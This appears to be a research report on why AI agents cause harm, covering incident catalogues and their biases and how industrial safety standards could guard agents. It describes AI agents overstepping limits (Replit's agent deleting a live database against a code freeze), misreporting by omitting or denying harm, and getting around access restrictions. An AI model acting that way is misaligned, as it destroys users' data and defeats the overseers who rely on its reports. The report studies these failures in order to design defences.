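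### Failures in bug reports

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs, for failures that developers had met in practice. They found 1,196 separate failures in 467 bug reports and proposed code changes from 229 projects, dated up to August 2025. They assigned 618 failures (51.7%) to the agent, 568 (47.5%) to outside conditions and 10 (0.8%) to both.

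Under their rules, a failure belongs to the agent if the agent's avoidable behaviour caused it, and to outside conditions if the cause was beyond the agent's direct control. For example, a failed call to a weather service is the agent's failure if the agent made up a setting that the service doesn't have, but it belongs to outside conditions if the request was valid and the service was down.

Outside conditions aren't the same as human mistakes. More than half of them (315 of 568) were failures of an external tool or service. Because people built those services, these failures are "traceable to people" in Samuel's very broad sense, which covers every failure. That doesn't mean anyone gave the agent a bad instruction or unsuitable permissions.

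The near-even split is also less precise than it looks. A second person labelled 150 of the failures without seeing the first labels, and the agreement statistic implies that the two chose the same source for about 85% of them. Another reader would therefore label roughly one failure in seven differently, and only four percentage points separate the agent's share from that of outside conditions.

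Li and colleagues also looked at 17 failures whose fixes they could identify. Developers fixed all ten failures that arose outside the agent without changing the agent, but fixed only four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself. They dealt with the other three by changing the configuration, the surrounding framework or the documentation. The sample is tiny, but here too developers sometimes made the fix outside the part at fault.

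### Incidents that did real harm

Most test runs and bug reports involve no harm to anyone. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, using AI agents to find, check and label them. In 72 of the incidents that passed their checks, an action the agent chose did real harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker.

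Two language models assigned each incident a cause, and a third settled their disagreements. These were the main causes of the 72:

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond the scope of its task | 10 |
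| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule | 7 |
| All others | | 11 |

Every cause on this list is something the agent did, and when a report named several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. HSE's list of phases leaned toward things people did.

Two of the coding rules especially affect the human share. The labellers recorded "wrong target" even where the task was unclear, so some of those 23 incidents may have begun with an ambiguous instruction. They used "unchecked authority" only if no other cause fitted. If an agent deleted the wrong database using access it never needed, the labellers would have recorded the wrong target but not the needless access.

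The human share then depends on which causes one counts as human faults. The following recoding is an illustration and not a result of the study:

| Counted as human faults | Incidents | Share of the 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 29% |
| Unchecked authority and wrong target | 44 | 61% |
| Unchecked authority, wrong target and goal overreach | 54 | 75% |

The case for the first row is that people decide what an agent may do without asking. The second row also depends on the view that people should state the target clearly and keep live systems separate from test systems. The third row depends on the further assumption that people should have stopped the agent from leaving its task.

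The 29% is probably too low for this set of incidents because of the last-resort rule. The 75% is probably too high, since an agent that goes beyond its task has usually departed from its instructions. The 23 wrong-target incidents account for most of the difference between the two figures, and classifying them would require reading each user's actual instruction.

The choice of coding rule also affects the result more than the small number of incidents does. If the 72 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the first row would run from about 20% to 41%, a range of 21 percentage points, while the recoding changes the figure by 46 points. When another model relabelled the incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose a different cause for 17 of the 72.

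### Taking away the hazard

A label for an incident's cause is an opinion that an experiment can test. Wang, Alam and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates reported incidents offline. It produced 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents, some of which had only been demonstrations by researchers. Each reconstruction contains a hazard, the part of the agent's surroundings identified as the cause in the incident report, such as a file that points to a live database. Nearly all also have a matched control with the same task but no hazard. A program checks the final state of the files and records for harm.

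The effect of the hazard is the difference between two rates:

effect = share of runs with harm when the hazard is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

The five models in the main test caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (17.9%) and 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), so the effect is 17.7 percentage points. In the 48 reconstructions that involved no attacker, the models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs with the hazard.

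The low rate of harm without the hazard is largely a product of the experiment's design, so it doesn't show that nearly all the harm came from the surroundings and therefore from the people who arranged them. Before testing any model, the researchers ran a scripted agent that behaved recklessly, and they accepted only controls in which even this agent did no harm. The experiment shows that the hazard was needed for the harm, which is useful to anyone choosing a safeguard, but it leaves open whether a competent agent should have avoided it.

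Even the worst of the five models caused no harm in 67% of runs with the hazard. A better agent can also prevent harm while the hazard is still there. The researchers later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the reconstructions. It caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models, and it avoided five mistakes that at least four of them had made.

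Wang, Alam and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and task. Differences between reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. However, the five models tested were all fairly recent. In the same setup, older or weaker models reproduced 23 of the 51 incidents that none of the five had repeated. Including them in the calculation could raise the 2% considerably.

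### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr. The case is a good test of these categories because the instructions are unusually well documented. The user had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission, and a code freeze was in force. The agent, which nobody had attacked, ran the destructive commands anyway and then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

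The agent broke a clear and repeated instruction, which was a behaviour fault. There was also a deployment fault, because the agent had credentials for the live database, which its development work shared with the public site. The case for a specification fault is weaker, although the agent's task seemed to need a database change, which would have conflicted with the freeze.

A catalogue could easily leave out one of this incident's faults. ROGUE-AI's labelling guide gives a broken code freeze as its example of instruction disregard. That label fits, but a count that allows only one cause per incident would then leave out the credentials. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by recording several features of each incident separately. It classifies the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands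 without approval for each, but within a coding task the user had delegated.

In ROGUE-AI's reconstruction, a user asks the agent to repair a search function in a demonstration program during a code freeze. According to a project file, the tests and the live site use the same database, and the tests begin by recreating one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore deletes 1,206 live records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the live records remained intact in all 15 sessions.

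This is good evidence that an ordinary step can cause a serious loss when a database is shared. It is weaker evidence about what happened at SaaStr, because the researchers had to choose a plausible route to the deletion. The one they chose, running a test with an unnoticed side effect, is a more innocent mistake than defying an order.

The researchers also ran the reconstruction with two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In three sessions each, the agents asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing, although the setup still used a shared database. So either separate databases or an agent that respected the freeze could have saved SaaStr's data.

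### Do agents miss the danger or ignore it?

An agent may cause harm because it has no way of knowing about a danger, or because it sees the danger and carries on. To separate these cases, Wang, Alam and colleagues took situations in which a model had usually caused harm and changed one thing at a time. Some changes were possible only in some situations, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

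| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83% to 98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| The task names a safe way to do the job | 17% to 60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | At most 62%, and 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

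Repeating a rule had much less effect than explaining what would go wrong. In the Replit reconstruction, for example, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. The results suggest that the agents often knew the rule but didn't connect it to the step they were about to take.

People could have prevented much of the harm by giving the agent more information. But almost any instruction could be improved, so this doesn't show that the original instructions were inadequate. A fairer standard is whether a competent person with the same task and files would have noticed the danger, but the study did not test people.

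One of the reconstructions is hard to judge by that standard. A user asks an agent to reorganise documents, some of which are stored in Apple's iCloud and exist on the computer only as zero-byte placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code both did this in every session, and neither recognised the danger. Many people wouldn't recognise it either, though a careful person might wonder why a document was empty.

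The researchers also cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times for each change they tested. A session could have several causes. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure it put on the agent, at least halved the harm. This is the study's closest measure of specification faults, although a request that leads to harm isn't always a mistake. In 53 sessions, a warning at least halved the harm whether it came early or late, so the agent apparently hadn't seen the danger.

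In 42 sessions, the agent kept choosing the harmful step whatever the researchers changed, even when a warning came directly before it. These are the clearest behaviour faults, and 37 of them came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such faults made up 38% of those two models' harmful sessions, compared with 5% for the two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined. Some of the sessions involved attackers, so these figures don't measure only ordinary failures. Still, the share of failures that trace back to people evidently depends on the agent, so a count dominated by one model may not apply to another.

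### Which failures become public?

Counts of real incidents depend on what people chose to report, and the first report can be wrong. A Tom's Hardware headline said that an unsupervised AI agent had reportedly deleted a Swedish television show's entire edit weeks before its release. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, who left the case out of their counts, the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The report was one of only two, out of 253, that conflicted with more detailed sources, though another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Misattribution of the cause may be more common among incidents that nobody investigated.

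Even accurate reports seldom include the details a reader would need to identify a specification fault, such as the agent's standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the last thing the agent read before it acted. Without these, an agent that followed an ambiguous request can look as if it acted on its own. This lack of detail is also why ROGUE-AI could not reproduce its cloud-computing version of the Kiro outage, so that version can't help settle whether Amazon or the press described the incident correctly.

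Many failures may never be catalogued because the agent doesn't mention them. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Users eventually notice a missing database but may never discover a wrongly altered record, so sudden, visible losses are probably overrepresented among publicly reported failures.

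Attackers are involved more often in the Agent Incident Registry, which contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. It has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody was harmed, 34 of 81 (42%) involved no attacker, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI's collection. The two collections cover different periods and have different rules for what to include. ROGUE-AI, for instance, counts attack campaigns described in threat reports separately from other real harm. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the records because their employer sells security products for agents.

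The choice of sources can even make autonomy appear to increase harm. In the same part of the registry, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records are weaknesses that security researchers reported before they caused harm. If we count only observed attacks and failures that involved no attacker, harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones, so the difference nearly disappears. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of their counts as failure rates. The earlier study of 695 incidents has a similar limitation because it depends on press coverage.

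Academic papers and bug reports also record different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues classified 397 failures from research papers alongside those from GitHub. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those in papers. Developers may be more likely to report a broken connection than a poor plan because a broken connection produces an error message.

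The direction of the overall bias is unclear. Companies that sell agents have a reason to blame the user's settings, as Amazon did, while journalists have a reason to prefer a story about a rogue machine. Suppose people cause 500 of 1,000 failures and agents cause the rest. If 2% of the human-caused failures and 10% of the agent-caused ones become public, a catalogue will contain 10 of the first and 50 of the second, so people will appear to cause 17% of failures. If the two reporting rates are swapped, people will appear to cause 83%.

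## What do safety standards for automatic machines assume?

Accident catalogues come too late to help someone designing a new machine, so engineers of industrial equipment follow safety standards, which set out how to look for dangers in advance and how reliable the protection has to be. The most general is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s as an alternative to electrical relays, many engineers objected that relay logic was easier to understand and verify, and that software faults could stay hidden until some unusual condition triggered them (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the current one in 2010.

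The standard deals with functional safety, which comes from systems that detect danger and respond to it. For example, a light curtain on a press provides functional safety, but a steel fence around the press doesn't.

Machine builders also use three related standards. ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce a machine's risks. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 both cover the control systems that reduce those risks. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that a builder can choose either. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 to machinery and keeps its safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849 has older origins and grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e.

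### From a hazard to a required level

Engineers first describe the machine and how people will use it, then list its hazards. On a power press, the slide can crush a hand, a broken tool can fly out, and the press can start while someone is clearing a jam. For each hazard, they estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

If it isn't, the first choice is to change the machine. For example, a mechanical feed might keep hands out of the press. HSE's *Control systems* likewise advises companies to consider inherently safe design and to prefer simple technical solutions to complex ones. If a hazard remains, engineers define a safety function to deal with it. For the press guard, the function might be to disengage the clutch, apply the brake and stop the slide within 0.2 seconds if anything breaks the light while the slide is closing.

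The engineers then decide how reliable this function must be. IEC 61508 has four levels, each with two scales:

| Level | Needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
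| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The first scale suits something like an emergency shutdown valve. If a plant needs the valve once a year and the valve fails one time in 200, an accident will follow about once in 200 years. A press guard that workers trigger 2,500 times a year would fail 12 or 13 times a year at the same odds, so engineers use the hourly scale instead.

Suppose a company will accept one crushed hand per press in 10,000 years because of a failed guard. With 1,000 presses, that means one injury every ten years. If each press runs for 2,000 hours a year and every dangerous failure of the guard injures somebody, the limit is:

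1 ÷ (10,000 × 2,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour

This limit falls within SIL 3. If workers noticed nine in ten failures before getting hurt, the limit would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which falls within the less strict SIL 2. The required level therefore depends on a judgement about how people behave as well as on how much harm the company will accept.

Engineers can also choose a level without estimating rates, by grading how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. A press that can take off a hand, that workers reach into all day and that closes too fast to dodge would need the highest level in ISO 13849, performance level e, which corresponds to SIL 3. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) design the controls of a paper-cutting guillotine to the same level.

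Engineers then write the function and its level into a safety requirements specification and build the guard to match. At each stage of design, they verify that the result meets the previous stage's requirements. Once the guard is finished, they validate it on the real press, for instance by interrupting the light and measuring how long the slide takes to stop. If something changes later, they have to return to the stage it affects. For example, they would have to recalculate the safety distance if a new brake took longer to stop the slide.

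### Calculated rates and prescribed methods

Random hardware failures can be calculated from the record of similar parts. Suppose the guard's output relay fails dangerously once in a million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is 20 times the limit. The obvious remedy is a second relay, so that either one can stop the press. If a technician tests both after every 2,000 hours of running, and 2% of a relay's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as overheating, the calculation is:

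separate failures that overlap: (10⁻⁶)² × 2,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

failures with a shared cause: 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

total ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The two relays now use less than half of the limit, and failures of the light curtain, the logic and the brake have to fit within the rest. About 90% of the relays' remaining failures come from causes that affect both relays, so a third relay of the same kind would hardly help.

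The calculation leaves out systematic failures, such as those caused by assuming too low a hand speed. Data about relays cannot be used to estimate how often somebody will reach in at the wrong moment, fast enough to be hurt.

IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how people should work, with stricter demands at higher levels. At all four levels, it highly recommends programming languages that let a computer catch many mistakes, and advises programmers to avoid features that are hard to verify. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends systematic checks of a language's most error-prone parts. Lundteigen describes a safety controller made by ABB whose programming software enforces such rules and won't load a program that breaks certain ones.

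Testing can supplement these methods. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, where the very low target failure rates make it hardest to do.

A level therefore means different things for hardware and software. SIL 3 rests on a calculated failure rate for the relays, but for software it means that the developers used methods considered rigorous enough for that level. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers mainly appeal to the standards to show that software is fit for use, and support this with evidence such as tests.

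### Testing the assumptions on the guard and the agent

IEC 61508 separates a safety function from the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that creates the hazard. For example, a factory press is equipment under control, and its guard performs the safety function. A coding agent could also be equipment under control, with something else to contain its mistakes. But a company that gives an agent access to a live database and trusts it to be careful is relying on the agent to perform the safety function. The standard's method then has to work for the agent, and that method depends on several assumptions.

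Engineers must be able to state the safety function completely. They can do this for the press guard in a sentence or two, although the error about hand speed shows that a complete statement can still be wrong. The rule "Never delete a table in the live database" is exact, but it covers only a small part of what the coding agent could damage.

Behaviour must also be repeatable, so that test results are evidence of how the machine will behave later. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe across all its functions. An engineer can come close to proving this for the guard's 32 cases, but not for a coding agent, whose results vary from run to run.

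Engineers could measure an agent's failure rate and treat its errors as random, like a relay's unpredictable failures, if the rate were stable. A relay wears out in much the same way in any factory with similar conditions, but an agent's failure rate depends on its tasks, its instructions and what it finds in the files. A rate measured on routine bug fixes is a poor guide to the rate on a database migration. Redundancy may also help less with agents. If two copies of an agent share half of their mistakes, using one to check the other can at best roughly halve the rate of harm, whereas the second relay cut the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of about 45.

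The method also assumes that people can list the hazards beforehand. Even for a press, they can never be sure the list is complete, but the task is easier because the slide moves in only one direction and people have been getting hurt by presses for a long time. Nobody can list everything a coding agent might do, so listing what it could damage is more practical, such as the live database, the backups and customers' records. Lundteigen warns that drawing the boundary of the equipment too narrowly can hide dangerous interactions. According to the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the tests erased part of the live database, which an analysis limited to the agent and the code would have missed.

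Safety standards assume that a machine's design stays fixed between reviews. This assumption often fails even in ordinary factories, and HSE traced a fifth of the control-system incidents it examined to changes made after commissioning. *Design and implementation of safety systems* (Hodgins, 2024) gives the example of a technician who smooths out a sensor's jumpy reading. The change seems harmless, but it can make the sensor respond too slowly in an emergency, and often nobody reviews it. A coding agent's developer may replace the underlying model, while users change the agent's instructions and connect new tools. A company can review those changes, and it may be able to stay on one version of the model. But the agent also changes the software it works on, so its surroundings may change during a single task.

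Finally, the machine must be able to reach a safe state. For the press, that means stopping. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting off power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which needs power and water. Stopping a coding agent is safe between most steps, but if it stops halfway through moving a database, the records may be split between two places. Engineers can often create a safe state in software. For example, many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent has no comparable way to take back an email it has already sent.

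The coding agent most clearly fails the tests of complete specification and repeatability. People can partly meet the other three tests by limiting what the agent can access, controlling its updates and making its actions reversible.

Workers sometimes look for a way around the guard, but the press never does, because it has no means of discovering that a blocked beam made it stop. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents sometimes got around access restrictions when ordinary errors blocked their tasks. A list of component failures would not include this behavior, and treating it as an attack would not fully solve the problem. In its summary of the next edition of Part 1, IEC (2026) explains that the standard's only requirements on malevolent action are in the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to other standards for security.

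Companies often rely on a person to approve an agent's dangerous commands. HSE treats a person who must act to prevent harm as part of the safety system, and typically assumes they will fail one time in ten, or one time in 100 if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If an agent proposed 20 destructive commands a year, a reviewer who failed at the typical rate would miss two of them. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day may do worse, because HSE's figures are for well-designed systems.

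### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition grades AI techniques by level, as it does programming methods. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The post also quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7, which states that AI can support "supervisory actions" very efficiently in diverse channels of a system. Diverse channels are built in different ways so that they are less likely to fail together.

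Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. This overstates the grades, since "not recommended" leaves room for a developer who can justify the choice. But it may be close to true in practice, because developers have to show that the software's specification is correct, that the design is free of built-in faults, that people can understand it and that its behaviour is predictable. Lundteigen argues that all four are difficult to show for a trained system, because its specification is partly implicit in its training data and nobody can review its code in the usual way. She also allows that training could make a system safer by preparing it for more situations than its designers first encountered. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical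 systems.

Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's summary of Part 1 lists a clarification of how AI fits the standard's scope, but refers readers to outside guidance for most of the detail. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 3, on software, adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Such testing would be useful for any agent whose model or instructions change often.

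*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the 2025 draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI published for comment, divides AI software into three classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, which engineers can develop and check by existing methods. It would apply to class II only together with a separate specification for AI, and it would not apply to class III, for which adequate methods are lacking. A general-purpose language model would probably fall into class III if it had to perform a safety function by itself. The draft lets engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer could meet SIL 3 while the model running on it had no level. The final text may differ.

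### Do the standards lower accident rates?

For random failures, companies can check the calculations against experience. Lundteigen describes how plant operators record dangerous failures, recalculate the failure rate and test the equipment more often if the rate is too high. If a shutdown valve fails twice as often as its designers expected, testing it twice as often brings the chance that it is out of order back to roughly the intended value.

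Methods for preventing systematic failures are harder to check. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence could be found that risk varies with the safety integrity level (SIL), as the standards assume. If it doesn't, the extra work required at SIL 3 may be very expensive without preventing accidents.

Comparing accident rates between safety integrity levels (SILs) would not show whether the extra rigour of the higher levels helps, because companies use those levels where the danger is greater. Suppose SIL 3 guards fail a tenth as often as SIL 2 guards but are fitted to presses where a failure is ten times as likely to injure somebody. Both groups of presses would have the same injury rate, and the extra rigour would appear useless.

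Even with identical presses, failures at these levels are rare. A thousand presses running 2,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous guard failure in ten years at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and about ten at 5 × 10⁻⁷. To detect that difference, a regulator would have to follow many presses for years and record each guard's level, hours of use and failures. It would also have to sort the failures by cause, since better relays could produce the same improvement as better software.

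The evidence from accidents is thin and ambiguous. The software-engineering blog The Shape of Code describes a search for the word "software" in US aviation accident reports from January 2000 to August 2005. None of the 44 reports it found attributed the accident to software. This could be because strict development rules worked, or because investigators tended to record pilot error as the cause. The search also covers less than six years and ends long before the 737 MAX crashes.

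Hodgins, who works for the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, writes that systematic failures have not decreased as fast as random ones over the past three decades. He gives no figures, and his employer sells products meant to prevent such failures. If he is right, the prescribed methods may be weak, or people may not be following them. His example of the unreviewed sensor change suggests that people are not following them, since the standards already require companies to control changes.

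Process rules could still be worthwhile without proof that they lower accident rates. They require people to write down what a safety function must do and have someone check it, and HSE and Lutz both found many faults at this stage. The evidence is weakest for the more specific claim that each step up in level reduces the risk from software by a definite amount.

McDermid considered relying more on evidence about the finished product, such as analysis and test results that bear directly on a particular hazard, and less on whether developers had followed a prescribed process. He concluded that neither approach could readily show that software had met the usual test in British safety law, which requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means weighing the benefit of each further precaution against its cost.

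## Which safety standards can be applied to machines that reason?

A company that wants to use a reasoning machine where it could do harm can apply safety engineering in three ways. It can add a simple mechanism that limits what the machine can do, follow newer standards written for components that learn, or build its own argument that the whole system is safe enough. Many projects combine these approaches.

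### A simple guard around a complex machine

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified mechanism monitors a complex machine and takes over if necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller, which performs well but can't be fully verified, and a simpler one, which performs worse but can be verified. A switch transfers control to the simpler one before the system reaches a state it couldn't recover from.

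Suppose a reasoning machine plans the movements of a robot arm that must stay out of the area where a person works. The arm moves at up to 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 10 metres per second every second, and the guard takes 0.05 seconds to react:

distance needed to stop = 2 × 0.05 + 2² ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres

If the guard brakes whenever the arm comes within 30 centimetres of the boundary, the arm stops in time whatever the planner does. The safety argument depends only on the guard, the brakes and the physics, so engineers can assess them under IEC 61508 as they would a press guard. They can replace the planner without repeating that assessment, provided the arm's top speed and load stay the same.

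Aviation already uses this approach. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has fainted, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Here the complex controller is the pilot, and the system can work without determining why the pilot isn't reacting. The standards body ASTM has had a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, F3269, since 2017.

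A guard has to detect danger and respond to it safely. The 737 MAX's MCAS did neither when a faulty sensor led it to push the nose down. A guard that intervenes too readily also gives people a reason to disable it, and Uber had switched off its test car's built-in emergency braking before the crash in Tempe.

### Agents that write code and send messages

A robot arm is dangerous when it is in the wrong position, and its safe state is standing still. Some of a coding agent's hazards are nearly as simple. For example, a company can set its live database to refuse any command from the agent's account to delete a table, and a person can delete tables on the rare occasions when that is necessary.

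The company can enforce this rule more reliably in the database than in a guard that reads the agent's commands. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the agent only ran some tests, and the tests deleted the live records. A guard would have found nothing alarming in the agent's commands, and by Rice's theorem no guard can work out in advance what every program will do. The database received an explicit command to delete a table and could have refused it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues for restricting an agent's privileges outside the language model. An instruction in the prompt doesn't restrict those privileges, because the model can ignore it.

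The typical human reviewer described earlier would miss two of an agent's 20 destructive commands a year, while a database rule that fails on one attempt in 1,000 would let one through every 50 years. The 50-year estimate assumes that the agent gives up when the database refuses. But Jha and colleagues found agents that looked for ways around restrictions. An agent that tries another account after each refusal will find a gap much sooner, so the rule has to withstand something close to a deliberate attack.

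Where no safe state exists, engineers can sometimes create one by delaying the consequences of an action. They can keep deleted files for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or release a change to 1% of users before the rest. A delay helps only if a person or an automated check detects the mistake in time.

Messages are harder to guard because the danger is in their meaning. A simple filter can block emails to outside addresses, but it can't detect a promise to refund a customer money the company doesn't owe. Another language model might detect it, but that model would be neither simple nor verified, and it might fail in the same ways as the first.

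*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed proposals for agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It found that developers in all four fields rarely combined formal verification with monitoring during use. Engineers could combine the two more often, because they can verify a guard even when they can't verify the agent it monitors.

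### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A sensor that can't detect an obstacle in certain light is an example of inadequate design. The Waymo car that detected flood water and drove on at reduced speed is probably another.

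Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, show how the older standard can miss such a hazard in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software decides whether the road is suitable, and if it misjudges the road, drivers may let go where they still need to steer.

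ISO 26262 grades a hazard by the severity of the injury, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver can control it. Hazards are rated from A to D or, for lesser risks, "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard that could cause severe injury but that drivers can normally control gets QM only if the situation has a low or very low probability. The hands-off feature got QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard still needs further assessment because drivers could be badly hurt and can't always prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest checking the road with several kinds of sensing. They assume in their example that the remaining risk is too high, so they show how a hazard rated QM under one standard can still pose too much risk under the other, but not how often that happens.

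Developers using ISO 21448 must also decide how much risk is acceptable. One criterion is that the feature should be no more dangerous than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Developers then turn that criterion into measurable targets for particular kinds of situation and test the feature against them in simulation and on the road.

They also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. A statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of how many remain. The chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is about:

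number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of situations recorded

If developers have recorded 10,000 situations and 12 kinds occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next situation will be of an unrecorded kind is 0.12%. A fleet that meets 100,000 situations a day would then meet about 120 of unrecorded kinds, most of them harmless.

The rule assumes that future situations resemble the recorded ones, so ISO 21448 relies on an operational design domain, a statement of the roads, weather and speeds the car is suitable for. A general-purpose agent has no natural equivalent, because every new tool and project brings new situations. A company can give a coding agent a narrower domain, such as one program and a fixed set of tools, but the agent then loses some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

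### Standards for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 when a safety-related part of a road vehicle contains an AI model. Developers who follow it specify and check the training data as well as the finished component.

Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. An AI model can perform part of a safety function, an AI system can control equipment while a conventional safety function keeps it safe, and developers can use AI to design a safety function. The robot arm with its guard is an example of the second use. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

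Its planned successor, TS 22440, does set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN, developers will use it together with existing functional safety standards. It could therefore be the separate AI specification that the draft of IEC 61508 requires for its middle class of AI software.

Aviation regulators are proceeding in steps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that teams with them and AI that acts more independently, and its 2024 guidance covers only the first two. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that stop learning before they enter service. Test results for these models stay relevant for longer than results for models that keep learning,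 although the aircraft may still meet conditions that the tests didn't cover.

| Document | Main use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles: hazards without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions in general | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI models in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI and safety functions | In draft; voting on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |

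The date for TS 22440 comes from the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples.

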